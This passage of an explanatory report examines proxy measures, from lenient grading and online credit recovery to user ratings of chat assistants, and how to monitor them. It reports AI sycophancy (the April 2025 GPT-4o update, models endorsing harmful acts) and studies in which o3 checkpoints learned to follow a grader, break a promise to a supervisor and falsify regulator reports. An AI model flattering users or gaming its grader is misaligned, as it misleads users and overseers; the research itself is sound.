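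| High-school graduation within five years, Los Angeles | 0.8 points lower | 0.5 points higher |
| High-school graduation within five years, Maryland | 0.1 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| Enrolment in any college a year after school, Maryland | 0.6 points lower | No detectable change |
| Annual earnings in the first six years after school, Maryland | $56 to $145 lower | Slightly higher for three years, then no detectable change |

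A plausible explanation is that students work less when a B is easier to earn. But a student who narrowly passes avoids repeating the course and is more likely to stay until graduation.

Denning and colleagues estimate that general leniency costs students a combined $213,872 in lifetime earnings for each year that a more lenient teacher works, or roughly $2,300 for each of about 92 students. The estimate extrapolates a whole career from six years of earnings, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the amount.

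Lenient passing had limited long-run effects, but it moved some students from four-year to two-year colleges and reduced the number who completed a bachelor's degree. The graduation rate would reflect the benefit but not these harms. Later test scores didn't change, so a school that raised its graduation rate this way would have more graduates but no sign that they had learned more.

These studies followed human teachers, but course recommenders could make the problem worse. If the high-school results also hold in college, a grade-aware recommender like Morsy and Karypis's could steer students towards lecturers whose marking leaves them worse prepared.

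### Earning back a failed credit online

Credit recovery lets high-school students who have failed a course earn the credit without repeating the full course, often in a few weeks online. The software teaches and marks the course, so it isn't decision support in the strict sense.

Chalkbeat's *Credit recovery enrollment rose 13% since 2017, raising questions about graduation rigor* (2026) compares federal figures for 2017–18 and 2023–24. In North Carolina, enrollment rose from 16,882 to 46,133 students. Much of the growth probably came from students who failed courses during the pandemic and from the spread of online teaching. But Samantha Viano, who studies credit recovery, told Chalkbeat that schools sometimes push students into it mid-year, before they have failed anything. A school could use a warning system like Wisconsin's to pick these students, and pressure to raise its graduation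 rate would give it a reason to do so.

There are good reasons to doubt how much students learn in online credit recovery courses. Heinrich and Cheng (2022), in *Does Online Credit Recovery in High School Support or Stymie Later Labor Market Success?*, describe hundreds of classroom observations in which students often ignored the teaching videos and searched the web for quiz answers. They also cite an estimate that the online courses cost about half as much as classroom ones.

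Randomised trials give a less alarming picture. In Los Angeles, researchers used a lottery to assign students who had failed algebra or ninth-grade English to a five-week summer class. Some classes used a vendor's online course, and in others a teacher led the lessons. Peko-Spicer, Rickles and Clements (2024), in *Online Credit Recovery*, report the share who finished high school on time:

| Failed course | Students in the trial | Graduated on time, online class | Graduated on time, teacher-led class |
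|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra 1 | 613 | 73% | 76% |
| English 9 | 1,124 | 59% | 61% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, nor was the difference in what students knew about the subject at the end of the class. Students were less likely to pass online, by 7 percentage points in algebra and 15 in English, which counts against the idea that the software simply hands out credits. An earlier trial in Chicago also found no difference in graduation, although Viano (2023), in *Online Credit Recovery School-Level Enrollment*, notes that the trial's online students scored lower on the end-of-course exam.

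With 613 students, the algebra comparison could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points in graduation. The online classes in Los Angeles also had a qualified teacher in the room, which many schools don't provide. Most importantly, everyone in both trials took some form of credit recovery, so the results can't show whether either form is as good as repeating the whole course. They do suggest that a supervised online class is about as good as a teacher-led one at getting students to graduate.

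Studies without random assignment are more critical of online credit recovery. Viano's review of them finds that online students were more likely to pass and graduate than classmates who made up credits face to face, but had lower test scores. In one large Midwestern district, Heinrich and Cheng estimate that students who took online credit recovery earned nearly $3,000 less in their fourth year after high school than other students who had failed a course. The estimated gaps in the first three years were smaller and not statistically significant.

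Schools decide who takes a course online, and they may choose students who were already weaker academically. Heinrich and Cheng try to correct for this by using differences in which courses each school offered. Their method assumes that those differences affected earnings only by changing who took credit recovery online. This assumption may not hold, because some of the courses were vocational or advanced and could raise earnings directly, though the paper's statistical checks didn't detect a problem. Earnings records covered 6,278 students for the first year but only 2,249 for the fourth.

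Viano studied whole schools in North Carolina between 2012–13 and 2016–17. When a school put more of its failing students into online credit recovery, more of them made up their credits, although the gains tailed off once about three-quarters were enrolled. Graduation rose in schools that kept increasing enrolment for four years, and there was no sign that the share of students proficient in state exams fell. Switching to online recovery may therefore do no measurable harm to a school's exam results, but that doesn't establish that the students who took it learned the course.

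A district can check whether students learned the material without waiting for earnings data by giving a sample of them its own supervised exam after they complete the vendor's course. If the district judges the product only by credits earned, it gives the vendor a reason to make the quizzes easier.

### Was the rise in high-school graduation real?

American high school graduation rates climbed quickly after the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made schools answerable for them. Between 2000 and 2016, they rose by about 10 percentage points in household surveys and by 18 in figures based on schools' own reports. *Is the Rise of High School Graduation Rates Real?* (Harris, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested and found limited support for many observers' assumption that schools had cheated or lowered their standards.

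The researchers first asked whether the law had caused the increase in graduation rates. They compared districts that had been below their state's graduation target with those already above it, using data from 4,557 school districts in 34 states. The districts below the target improved more, even in comparisons within the same state, which suggests that the pressure had an effect. The researchers then looked for signs of four ways to inflate the rate.

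| Possible distortion | What the researchers found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Making a diploma easier to earn | Graduation rose somewhat faster in states that kept exit exams throughout than in states that never had them | Only four states kept exams throughout, and students usually took them before their final year |
| Replacing diplomas with the GED, an easier equivalency certificate | Schools awarded 5.8 diplomas for every GED in 2000 and 7.1 in 2008 | Easier diplomas could also reduce demand for the GED |
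| Using credit recovery | In Louisiana, it rose by 4–5 percentage points in schools facing sanctions | The records don't identify credit recovery, so the researchers inferred it from students taking extra courses |
| Recording dropouts as transfers | Transfers that the state couldn't easily verify rose only slightly in Louisiana | Other states may check their records less carefully |

The exit exams provide the most useful of these tests. If graduation rates had risen mainly because schools gave diplomas to students who knew less, they should have risen more slowly where students had to pass an outside exam. Some exams required only eighth-grade skills, but Brookings' *Are America's rising high school graduation rates real* points out that even this may be hard for a student on the edge of dropping out. Earlier research had also found that such exams reduced graduation. Schools could still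 have relaxed their standards after the exam or in subjects it didn't cover.

The GED evidence is weaker because it depends on the starting year. The paper reports 486,000 GEDs in 2000, 329,000 in 2002 and 467,000 in 2008, so a comparison starting in 2002 would suggest that GEDs became more common under the law. The figures also include many older adults.

In Louisiana, about half of students attended schools facing sanctions. The increase in credit recovery therefore amounts to two or three more students in every 100 statewide in a given year, while the graduation rate rose by about nine percentage points. Some of the additional students who took credit recovery would have graduated anyway. Credit recovery may have contributed to the rise, but it can't account for most of it.

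The transfer records are more mixed than the national figures. In Louisiana schools that weren't facing sanctions, dropouts fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of all students leaving the school. Missing records fell by 1.8 points, and hard-to-verify transfers rose by 1.9, though the rise wasn't statistically significant. Harris and colleagues interpret this as roughly equal parts real improvement, strategic behaviour and better record-keeping. False transfers could badly mislead a parent comparing two schools, but they can't explain the increase found in household surveys, which don't use schools' records.

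Teachers could have inflated graduation rates by passing more students. This remains untested, and Harris and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule it out. The 2026 study of lenient teachers allows a rough estimate of the effect. A year with teachers who passed students more readily raised graduation by 0.2 to 0.5 points. Four such years would raise it by 0.8 to 2 points if their effects added up, far less than the national increase of 10 to 18 points. Easier passing could explain most of the rise only if standards had loosened by much more than teachers usually differ from one another. That may have happened in some places, such as Washington, D.C., where grading norms changed until nearly everyone passed.

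The 2020 paper concludes that "at least some, and perhaps a substantial share" of the increase reflects real gains in skills. The journal version, *Is the rise in high school graduation rates real?* (2023), goes further and says that strategic behaviour is not a primary explanation. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the four distortions the researchers examined were too small to produce most of the rise. It doesn't measure what the additional graduates knew. Even so, it seriously challenges the assumption that a measure under pressure must become worthless. Many of the additional graduates spent longer in school and left with a real diploma, and some schools presumably achieved this by teaching them better.

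The rise in graduation rates before 2016 was largely real, but the evidence since then is less encouraging. EdTrust-New York's *The Readiness Question* (2026) reports that New York's rate rose by 9% between 2016 and 2022, which an earlier analysis attributed mainly to pandemic exemptions from state exams and other rule changes. The exemptions have ended, and the rate fell from 87% in 2022 to 85% in 2025 (EdTrust-New York, 2026). This fits the reasoning behind the exit-exam test, since graduation went up when the exams stopped holding students back. Nationally, Schwartz (2026) reports in *Are High School Graduates Ready for College Math?* that graduation has recovered from its pandemic dip while high-school maths proficiency is much lower.

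Only the evidence on online credit recovery involves software, but the evidence as a whole bears on the choice of a target variable, because "graduate" can describe different achievements in different years. In New York, many students were exempt from exams in 2021, so a model trained on that year's graduation data would probably overestimate the graduation chances of students who have to pass them.

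### Rules that reward completion

The pressure often comes from outside the school or college. In Texas, state ratings of schools include graduation rates. Chalkbeat reports that credit recovery enrolment in Houston rose by 122% between 2017–18 and 2023–24, while total enrolment fell. A state-appointed superintendent took over in 2023 and has won praise for better ratings, but the figures don't show how much credit recovery contributed to the improvement.

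According to Viano, Connecticut became the first state to require online credit recovery in high schools with a dropout rate of 8% or more, in 2013. These schools had to offer it whether or not they thought their students would learn well online.

A 2025 US law extended Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, to job-training programmes lasting between 8 and 15 weeks. A programme qualifies for these Workforce Pell Grants only if at least 70% of its students complete within 150% of the normal time and at least 70% of completers are in work 180 days later. England's university regulator, the Office for Students, set minimum outcomes in 2022. For full-time first degrees, it expects at least 80% of students to continue after the first year, 75% to complete, and 60% to go on to professional work, further study or another positive outcome.

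Both sets of rules sensibly consider what happens after a course as well as completion, because a training provider that passes people who can't do the job may find them hard to place. This protection is weaker when employers are desperate for staff, since completers will then find work whatever they learned. The results after completion also take months to appear in the figures.

A threshold also concentrates the pressure on a few people. Suppose a ten-week welding programme needs 14 of its 20 trainees to complete, and 13 are sure to pass. Its access to federal grants may then depend on one borderline trainee's mark. If an early warning system flags that trainee in week three, the instructor still has time to teach her to weld, but if the alert comes in week nine, the easiest response is to pass her whether or not she has learned.

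## User approval, engagement and task success in AI advisers

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions in ordinary language, act as decision-support systems whenever people ask them what to do about a job, an illness or a marriage. While a college waits a year to find out whether its retention rate has risen, a company that runs a chat assistant can learn within seconds whether a user liked an answer, and can train the next version on that feedback.

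### How ratings become answers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Developers start with a general language model and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals are used to score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Before a launch, OpenAI also tests the new version with a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between two answers, and how they use the product.

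User approval can affect an assistant twice, as a reward during training and as evidence that a new version is ready for release. Companies often add a preference model, which is trained on people's past choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer.

Suppose that Bridget, while still at Harrow Creek, asks a chat assistant about the boatyard job and about her accounting course.

| What the company records | The good it stands for | How the two could differ for Bridget |
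|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings and preferred answers | Advice that serves the user | She likes hearing that leaving is brave, but the assistant never mentions that she could take a year's leave |
| Return visits and time spent | Continuing value to the user | She comes back every night because she is still worried |
| Completed tasks | The user gets what she needs | The assistant finishes her accounting assignment, and she learns no accounting |

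### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

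The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Bridget asks whether to take the boatyard job, and the model could give either of two answers. The candid one explains what boatyard workers earn at forty and mentions a year's leave. The flattering one congratulates her on her courage. Suppose that:

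total reward = main score + weight × approval

| Answer | Main score | Approval | Total, weight 0.25 | Total, weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 9.25 | 11.75 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 8.25 | 12.75 |

Once the weight passes 0.5, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main score still prefers the candid one.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't among the things they were checking for. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive results from users.

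Those results were weak evidence because the trial measured much the same approval that the training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings by flattery would probably have done well in the trial.

OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or personality, even when the results from users look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This weighting should help with advice that people soon regret, but it won't catch advice whose faults they never discover. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports the effect of removing the ratings signal alone, so outsiders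 can't tell how much of the change the ratings caused.

### What flattering advice does to people

Milder flattery is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Reddit voters can be wrong about ethics, but the models also endorsed conduct that few people would defend. When they took a clear position on statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature on a document, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

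The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not to.

| Experiment | How far people felt they were in the right, with flattery | Willingness to repair the relationship, with flattery |
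|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The 10% fall in the live chat is about half a point on a seven-point scale. Neither the tone nor the label significantly changed these effects, so telling users they are talking to an AI probably won't protect them.

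Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the study's preprint that participants rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher for quality. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) adds that participants judged the flattering and unflattering models equally objective. A company that surveyed its users about objectivity would therefore not have detected the flattery. One likely reason is that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, instead defending them in neutral, academic language.

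Every participant in the experiments received advice, so the results can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more conciliatory. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right. The finding about ratings is more secure because it also held in the imagined disputes, for which the researchers had chosen cases where human judges agreed that the person was at fault.

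The Stanford team found that it could reduce the flattery by modifying models, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made the model more critical.

### How users rated risky conversations

Outside the laboratory, users also tend to approve of some conversations that could weaken their judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to check 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgements to Claude, or let it make personal decisions. The two lead researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

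Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But the classifiers flagged a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their own values or judgement, and these users often showed signs of regret. Some, for example, had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then told Claude "it wasn't me". Ratings therefore seem to reflect only the harm that users notice.

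This compares different conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious answers. People who bother to rate a conversation may also be unusual. The classifiers were within one severity level of human reviewers more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard when there are only four levels. Some users may also want to defer to Claude, with good reason, as a patient defers to a doctor.

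Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky answers, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and picked those the preference model scored highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores barely changed the share of risky answers. A preference model can therefore favour such answers less than raw user ratings do, but this one did little to prevent them.

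### What continued use reveals

Return visits seem to be better evidence than ratings. A user who comes back has had time to see how the last piece of advice turned out, and is choosing to spend more of her own time. Return visits can also be recorded for every user, while only some users leave ratings. Some of the argument for relying on use is moral, since a company that overrules its customers' choices is claiming to know what is good for them better than they do. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the general idea that people's choices show what they want.

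Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, set out when engagement is a good guide to what users want and when it isn't. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

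In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's view is the one that counts. The model concerns posts and videos, but it also fits exchanges with a chat assistant. Each exchange is worth v on average until the user has had enough, and takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. After each exchange there is a probability q that she still has something to gain. There is also a probability p that impulse carries her into the next exchange before she can think about stopping. If the visit is worth making at all, these assumptions imply:

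expected exchanges = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the useful exchanges, and the second covers the extra, impulsive ones. Suppose v = 2 and W = 1.

| Version of the assistant | q | p | Useful exchanges | Extra exchanges | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
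| More useful | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More tempting | 0.80 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.80 | 0.90 | 5 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

When users don't act on impulse, longer sessions mean happier users. But the "more useful" and "more tempting" versions both raise the average session from five exchanges to nine, and one of them leaves the user worse off than before. In the last row, a visit would do the user more harm than good, so her reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stops using it. A company could therefore see session length climb until its users suddenly quit.

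Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the problem would remain even if it earned nothing from their attention. They don't conclude that tempting content is always bad. They suggest collecting a small amount of data besides engagement to find out whether people use a particular product because they value it or because they find it hard to resist.

In this model, the decision to return is better evidence than the length of a visit, because the reflective self makes that decision. But the model assumes that she knows what a visit is worth to her. Cheng's participants wanted to return to an adviser whose flattery they apparently hadn't noticed. Return visits also don't measure the value of advice that settles a question for good. If an assistant helped Bridget decide about the boatyard in one evening, the company might record her as a lost user, much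 as Harrow Creek did with Irene.

Familiarity can raise ratings too. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version that drew on earlier conversations or a survey about their lives, and others used one that had no information about them. How competent, useful and close the AI seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. This is a problem for companies that plan to rely on long-term satisfaction, which may rise as people get used to a product even if its advice doesn't improve. The study also excluded anyone who missed a day, and companies similarly lose ratings from people who give up on their assistants.

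### Whether personal advice makes people better off

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. Participants completed questionnaires on mood, anxiety, depression and related aspects of well-being before and after the conversation, and again two to three weeks later.

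Of those who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed some suggestion. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, with rates above 60% at every level of stakes.

The personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the hobby chat. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09 on the researchers' scale. By the follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. Giving GPT-4o personal information about the user produced the most favourable result. People in that group followed the advice a little more often and had slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose adviser had no such information, but they still did no better than the hobby group.

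People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. The same was true in the hobby group, so following advice may just be a sign that someone was ready to make a change. A company that looked only at its own users would have missed this comparison and could easily have judged its advice more favorably.

Well-being in both groups ended up roughly where it began, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether personal advice is better than none. It also covered only one short conversation with one model and relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour. Three weeks may be too short to judge career advice, since someone who starts applying for better jobs could well feel worse for a month and be glad of it a year later.

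*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a longer trial that also found no lasting benefit, this time from an AI designed to build a relationship with its users. The AI briefly lifted people's mood, but over a month it had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Users enjoyed it less over time but stayed attached to it, so it would still look successful to a company that measured return visits.

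Evidence on financial advice is more favourable. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports Taha Choukhmane's finding that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend. The advice was weaker on how to adjust spending after a change in income. The research compares the advice with a standard and doesn't track people's finances, so it shows that the advice is often sound but doesn't show that people who ask for it end up richer.

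### Practice problems and exam marks

For some requests, completing the task provides nearly all of the good the user seeks. If an assistant helps a student file a financial aid form, and the form arrives on time with the right figures, she has what she needed. Homework is different because its purpose is for the student to learn by doing it.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, tested how practising with AI affected school students' maths learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes and four 90-minute maths sessions. Some students practised without AI, while others used either GPT Base, which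 worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer. All of them then took a test without help.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results as percentages of the control group's scores. To make them easier to compare, suppose students without AI solved 40 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the test.

| Group | Practice problems solved | Unaided test score |
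|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 60 |
| GPT Base (48% more practice problems solved, 17% lower test score) | 59 | 50 |
| GPT Tutor (127% more practice problems solved, about the same test score) | 91 | 60 |

A school that chose by practice scores would have ranked GPT Base above no AI, even though students who used GPT Base learned less. It would have been right to prefer GPT Tutor to GPT Base, but wrong to expect GPT Tutor to raise test scores. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests in its summary that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and did worse once they lost access to it. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have largely prevented this by leaving students part of the work to do.

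The trial covered a few sessions with a 2023 model. It doesn't show whether the lower scores lasted, and a better tutor might now produce real gains. As with online credit recovery, a college can judge an AI tutor by a supervised test that students take without the tutor.

### Learning what the grader rewards

Much of the approval that shapes an assistant now comes from graders, which are automated systems that score its answers during training. A model can score well by learning to give users what they want or by learning what the grader rewards, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the right things.

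Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and the company's leaders preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The measure is:

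grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate of the same behaviour when the grader opposes it

A large positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the leaders. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this gap in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On coding style, later versions sided more with the grader over both users and company leaders. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become easier to influence.

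The researchers then tested how the model handled a conflict between honesty and finishing its task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
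| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced a penalty unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

OpenAI didn't release these versions to the public, and the experiments concerned coding and office tasks, not personal advice. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party and tested whether the measure identified that party. It usually did, but less reliably for models trained to please users, the case closest to a flattering adviser.

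Even so, the results suggest that buyers can be misled if they test an AI adviser with questions that reveal what they want to hear. Suppose Harrow Creek asks an assistant twenty questions about transferring, worded so that the college obviously wants candid answers. A model that gives whatever answers it thinks the grader rewards could pass and still steer real students towards staying. In the o3 experiment, the later version broke its promise less often than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a test that was obviously measuring honesty would have ranked the later version as more honest.

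## Monitoring a proxy in use and correcting it

A system can pass every check before launch and still suffer from proxy drift. Harrow Creek can only find out by continuing to compare its proxies with the good they stand for. It could follow this plan:

1. Measure the good directly each year, on a random sample of students.
2. Keep a holdout group where that is fair.
3. Use a test whose standard does not move.
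4. Break the results down by group.
5. Name someone who can stop the system.

### Testing a random sample

England already does much of this for GCSEs, the exams that most pupils there take at 16. A rise in grades could mean better work or easier exams, so Ofqual, which regulates the exams, compares the results of a separate test with those of earlier years when it decides whether grades should change. Its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) reports that more than 13,500 pupils from 350 schools took the test in English or maths early that year.

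Harrow Creek should draw its sample from everyone who entered, including people who have left. Suppose 800 students stay each year and average 65 on a test. The college then persuades 50 more to stay, and they average 50. The average among enrolled students falls to 64.1, although nobody has learned less. Leavers are harder to reach, so the college may have to pay them to take the test.

A test also covers only part of what the college wants for its students. For the three-year review described in its statement of purpose, Harrow Creek could ask another random sample whether they would choose the same course or job again.

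The size of the sample depends on how small a change the college wants to notice. Suppose that test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and Harrow Creek wants to detect a fall of 3 points between two years. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (the power). *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard formula for the number of students in each year:

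n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 15² ÷ 3² = 7.84 × 50 = 392

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many students, so a 1.5-point fall would require 1,568 students a year, more than the college admits. With 100 students a year, the college could reliably detect only falls of about 6 points or more.

Three points is 0.2 standard deviations, which Kraft would class as a large effect for an education programme (*Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, 2020). According to the Center for Global Development, the median effect in the nearly 750 randomised trials he examined was 0.1. If learning at Harrow Creek fell by 0.1 standard deviations, a yearly sample of 392 would detect it less than a third of the time.

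### Keeping a holdout group where that is fair

A yearly test can show that students are learning less, but not whether the software is responsible. Harrow Creek needs a holdout group to find that out. The college would randomly choose some students and hide their risk scores from advisers. Advisers would call these students under the old rule, when they had an unpaid bill or a failed midterm.

The same group helps when the vendor retrains the model. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to decide which women should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Refitting the score to these women's records could repeat the asthma mistake and underestimate the risk for the kinds of patient whom aspirin protected. The paper proposes leaving a random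 group without scores, treating them according to ordinary good practice, and fitting the next version to their records. Using high-scoring patients who happened to go untreated would not be enough.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that leaving people out, though it sounds unethical, is often better than including everyone, because without a holdout group everyone gets less accurate scores. They prove that under certain assumptions the total loss under a holdout strategy need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of people. A population eight times as large would therefore have about half the loss per person. They assume that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes, which the evidence from Wisconsin gives some reason to doubt. But if the scores don't help, students in the holdout group lose nothing by going without them.

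A holdout is easiest to defend when there isn't enough help for everyone and nobody knows how well the help works. It would be wrong to hide a warning that a child is in immediate danger. In cases between these two, an organisation can use a weighted lottery, in which people with greater need have a better chance of getting help.

Suppose Harrow Creek's software flags 200 students and the advisers can call 100 of them. Without a call, half of the 200 have a 50% risk of leaving and the other half a 35% risk. If outcomes vary about as much with a call as without one, the number of students needed for a reliable estimate is proportional to the average of 1/p + 1/(1 − p), where p is a student's chance of a call.

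| Chance of a call, higher-risk half | Chance of a call, lower-risk half | Likely leavers among those called | Students needed, compared with an even lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 42.5 | The same |
| 80% | 20% | 47 | 1.6 times as many |
| 90% | 10% | 48.5 | 2.8 times as many |
| 100% | 0% | 50 | No comparison possible |

The 80–20 lottery reaches 94% as many likely leavers as strict ranking, and the college still learns whether the calls work. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) found similar trade-offs in human services data from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Lotteries could often achieve 90% of the best possible targeting while needing fewer than twice as many people as an ordinary trial. The study analyzed existing data and measured how well the lotteries reached people in need, not how much those people benefited.

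Many agencies have waiting lists, which make a lottery harder to run. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomly assigning applicants to faster or slower queues, with chances that depend on their risk scores. The paper illustrates the design with data from a housing programme.

### Using a test whose standard does not move

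A yearly comparison is useless if the test gets easier. *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) explains how England's test avoids this. Each subject has eight booklets, and every question appears in two of them. Some questions are also reused from year to year, so statisticians can put all ten years of results on one scale. They then estimate how many pupils reach the standard that earned a given grade in 2017.

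Even when a question is repeated, its results may not be comparable from year to year. In 2026 the researchers stopped using two English reading questions to link the years. The standard of marking had shifted on one, and news stories may have influenced pupils' answers to the other. Harrow Creek couldn't afford anything this elaborate, but it could keep some questions secret and reuse them. It could also mix old scripts in with the new ones, so that outside markers don't know which year they are marking.

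Students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. Those who took the English and maths tests in 2026 reported making less effort than those in 2017. Ofqual estimated that lower motivation might explain part of the fall in English results, but not most of it. Harrow Creek could make a similar check with a short questionnaire after the test.

### Breaking results down by group

An average can hide a loss that affects only some students. NAGB, the board that oversees America's national school tests, reports that 12th-grade maths and reading scores fell by an average of 3 points between 2019 and 2024. Scores fell throughout the range except at the 90th percentile, so a school that watched only its best students would have missed the decline.

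A proxy may also track the good for most students but fail for one group, so the proxymate package allows a separate check for each group. Separate checks require a larger sample. If a quarter of Harrow Creek's 392 students are the first in their family to attend college, that group has 98 people, and the college could reliably detect only a fall of 6 points or more among them. To detect smaller falls, it could test more of these students or combine several years. Checking more groups also makes false alarms more likely. If the college checks four separate groups at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% when nothing has changed.

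### Deciding who can stop the system

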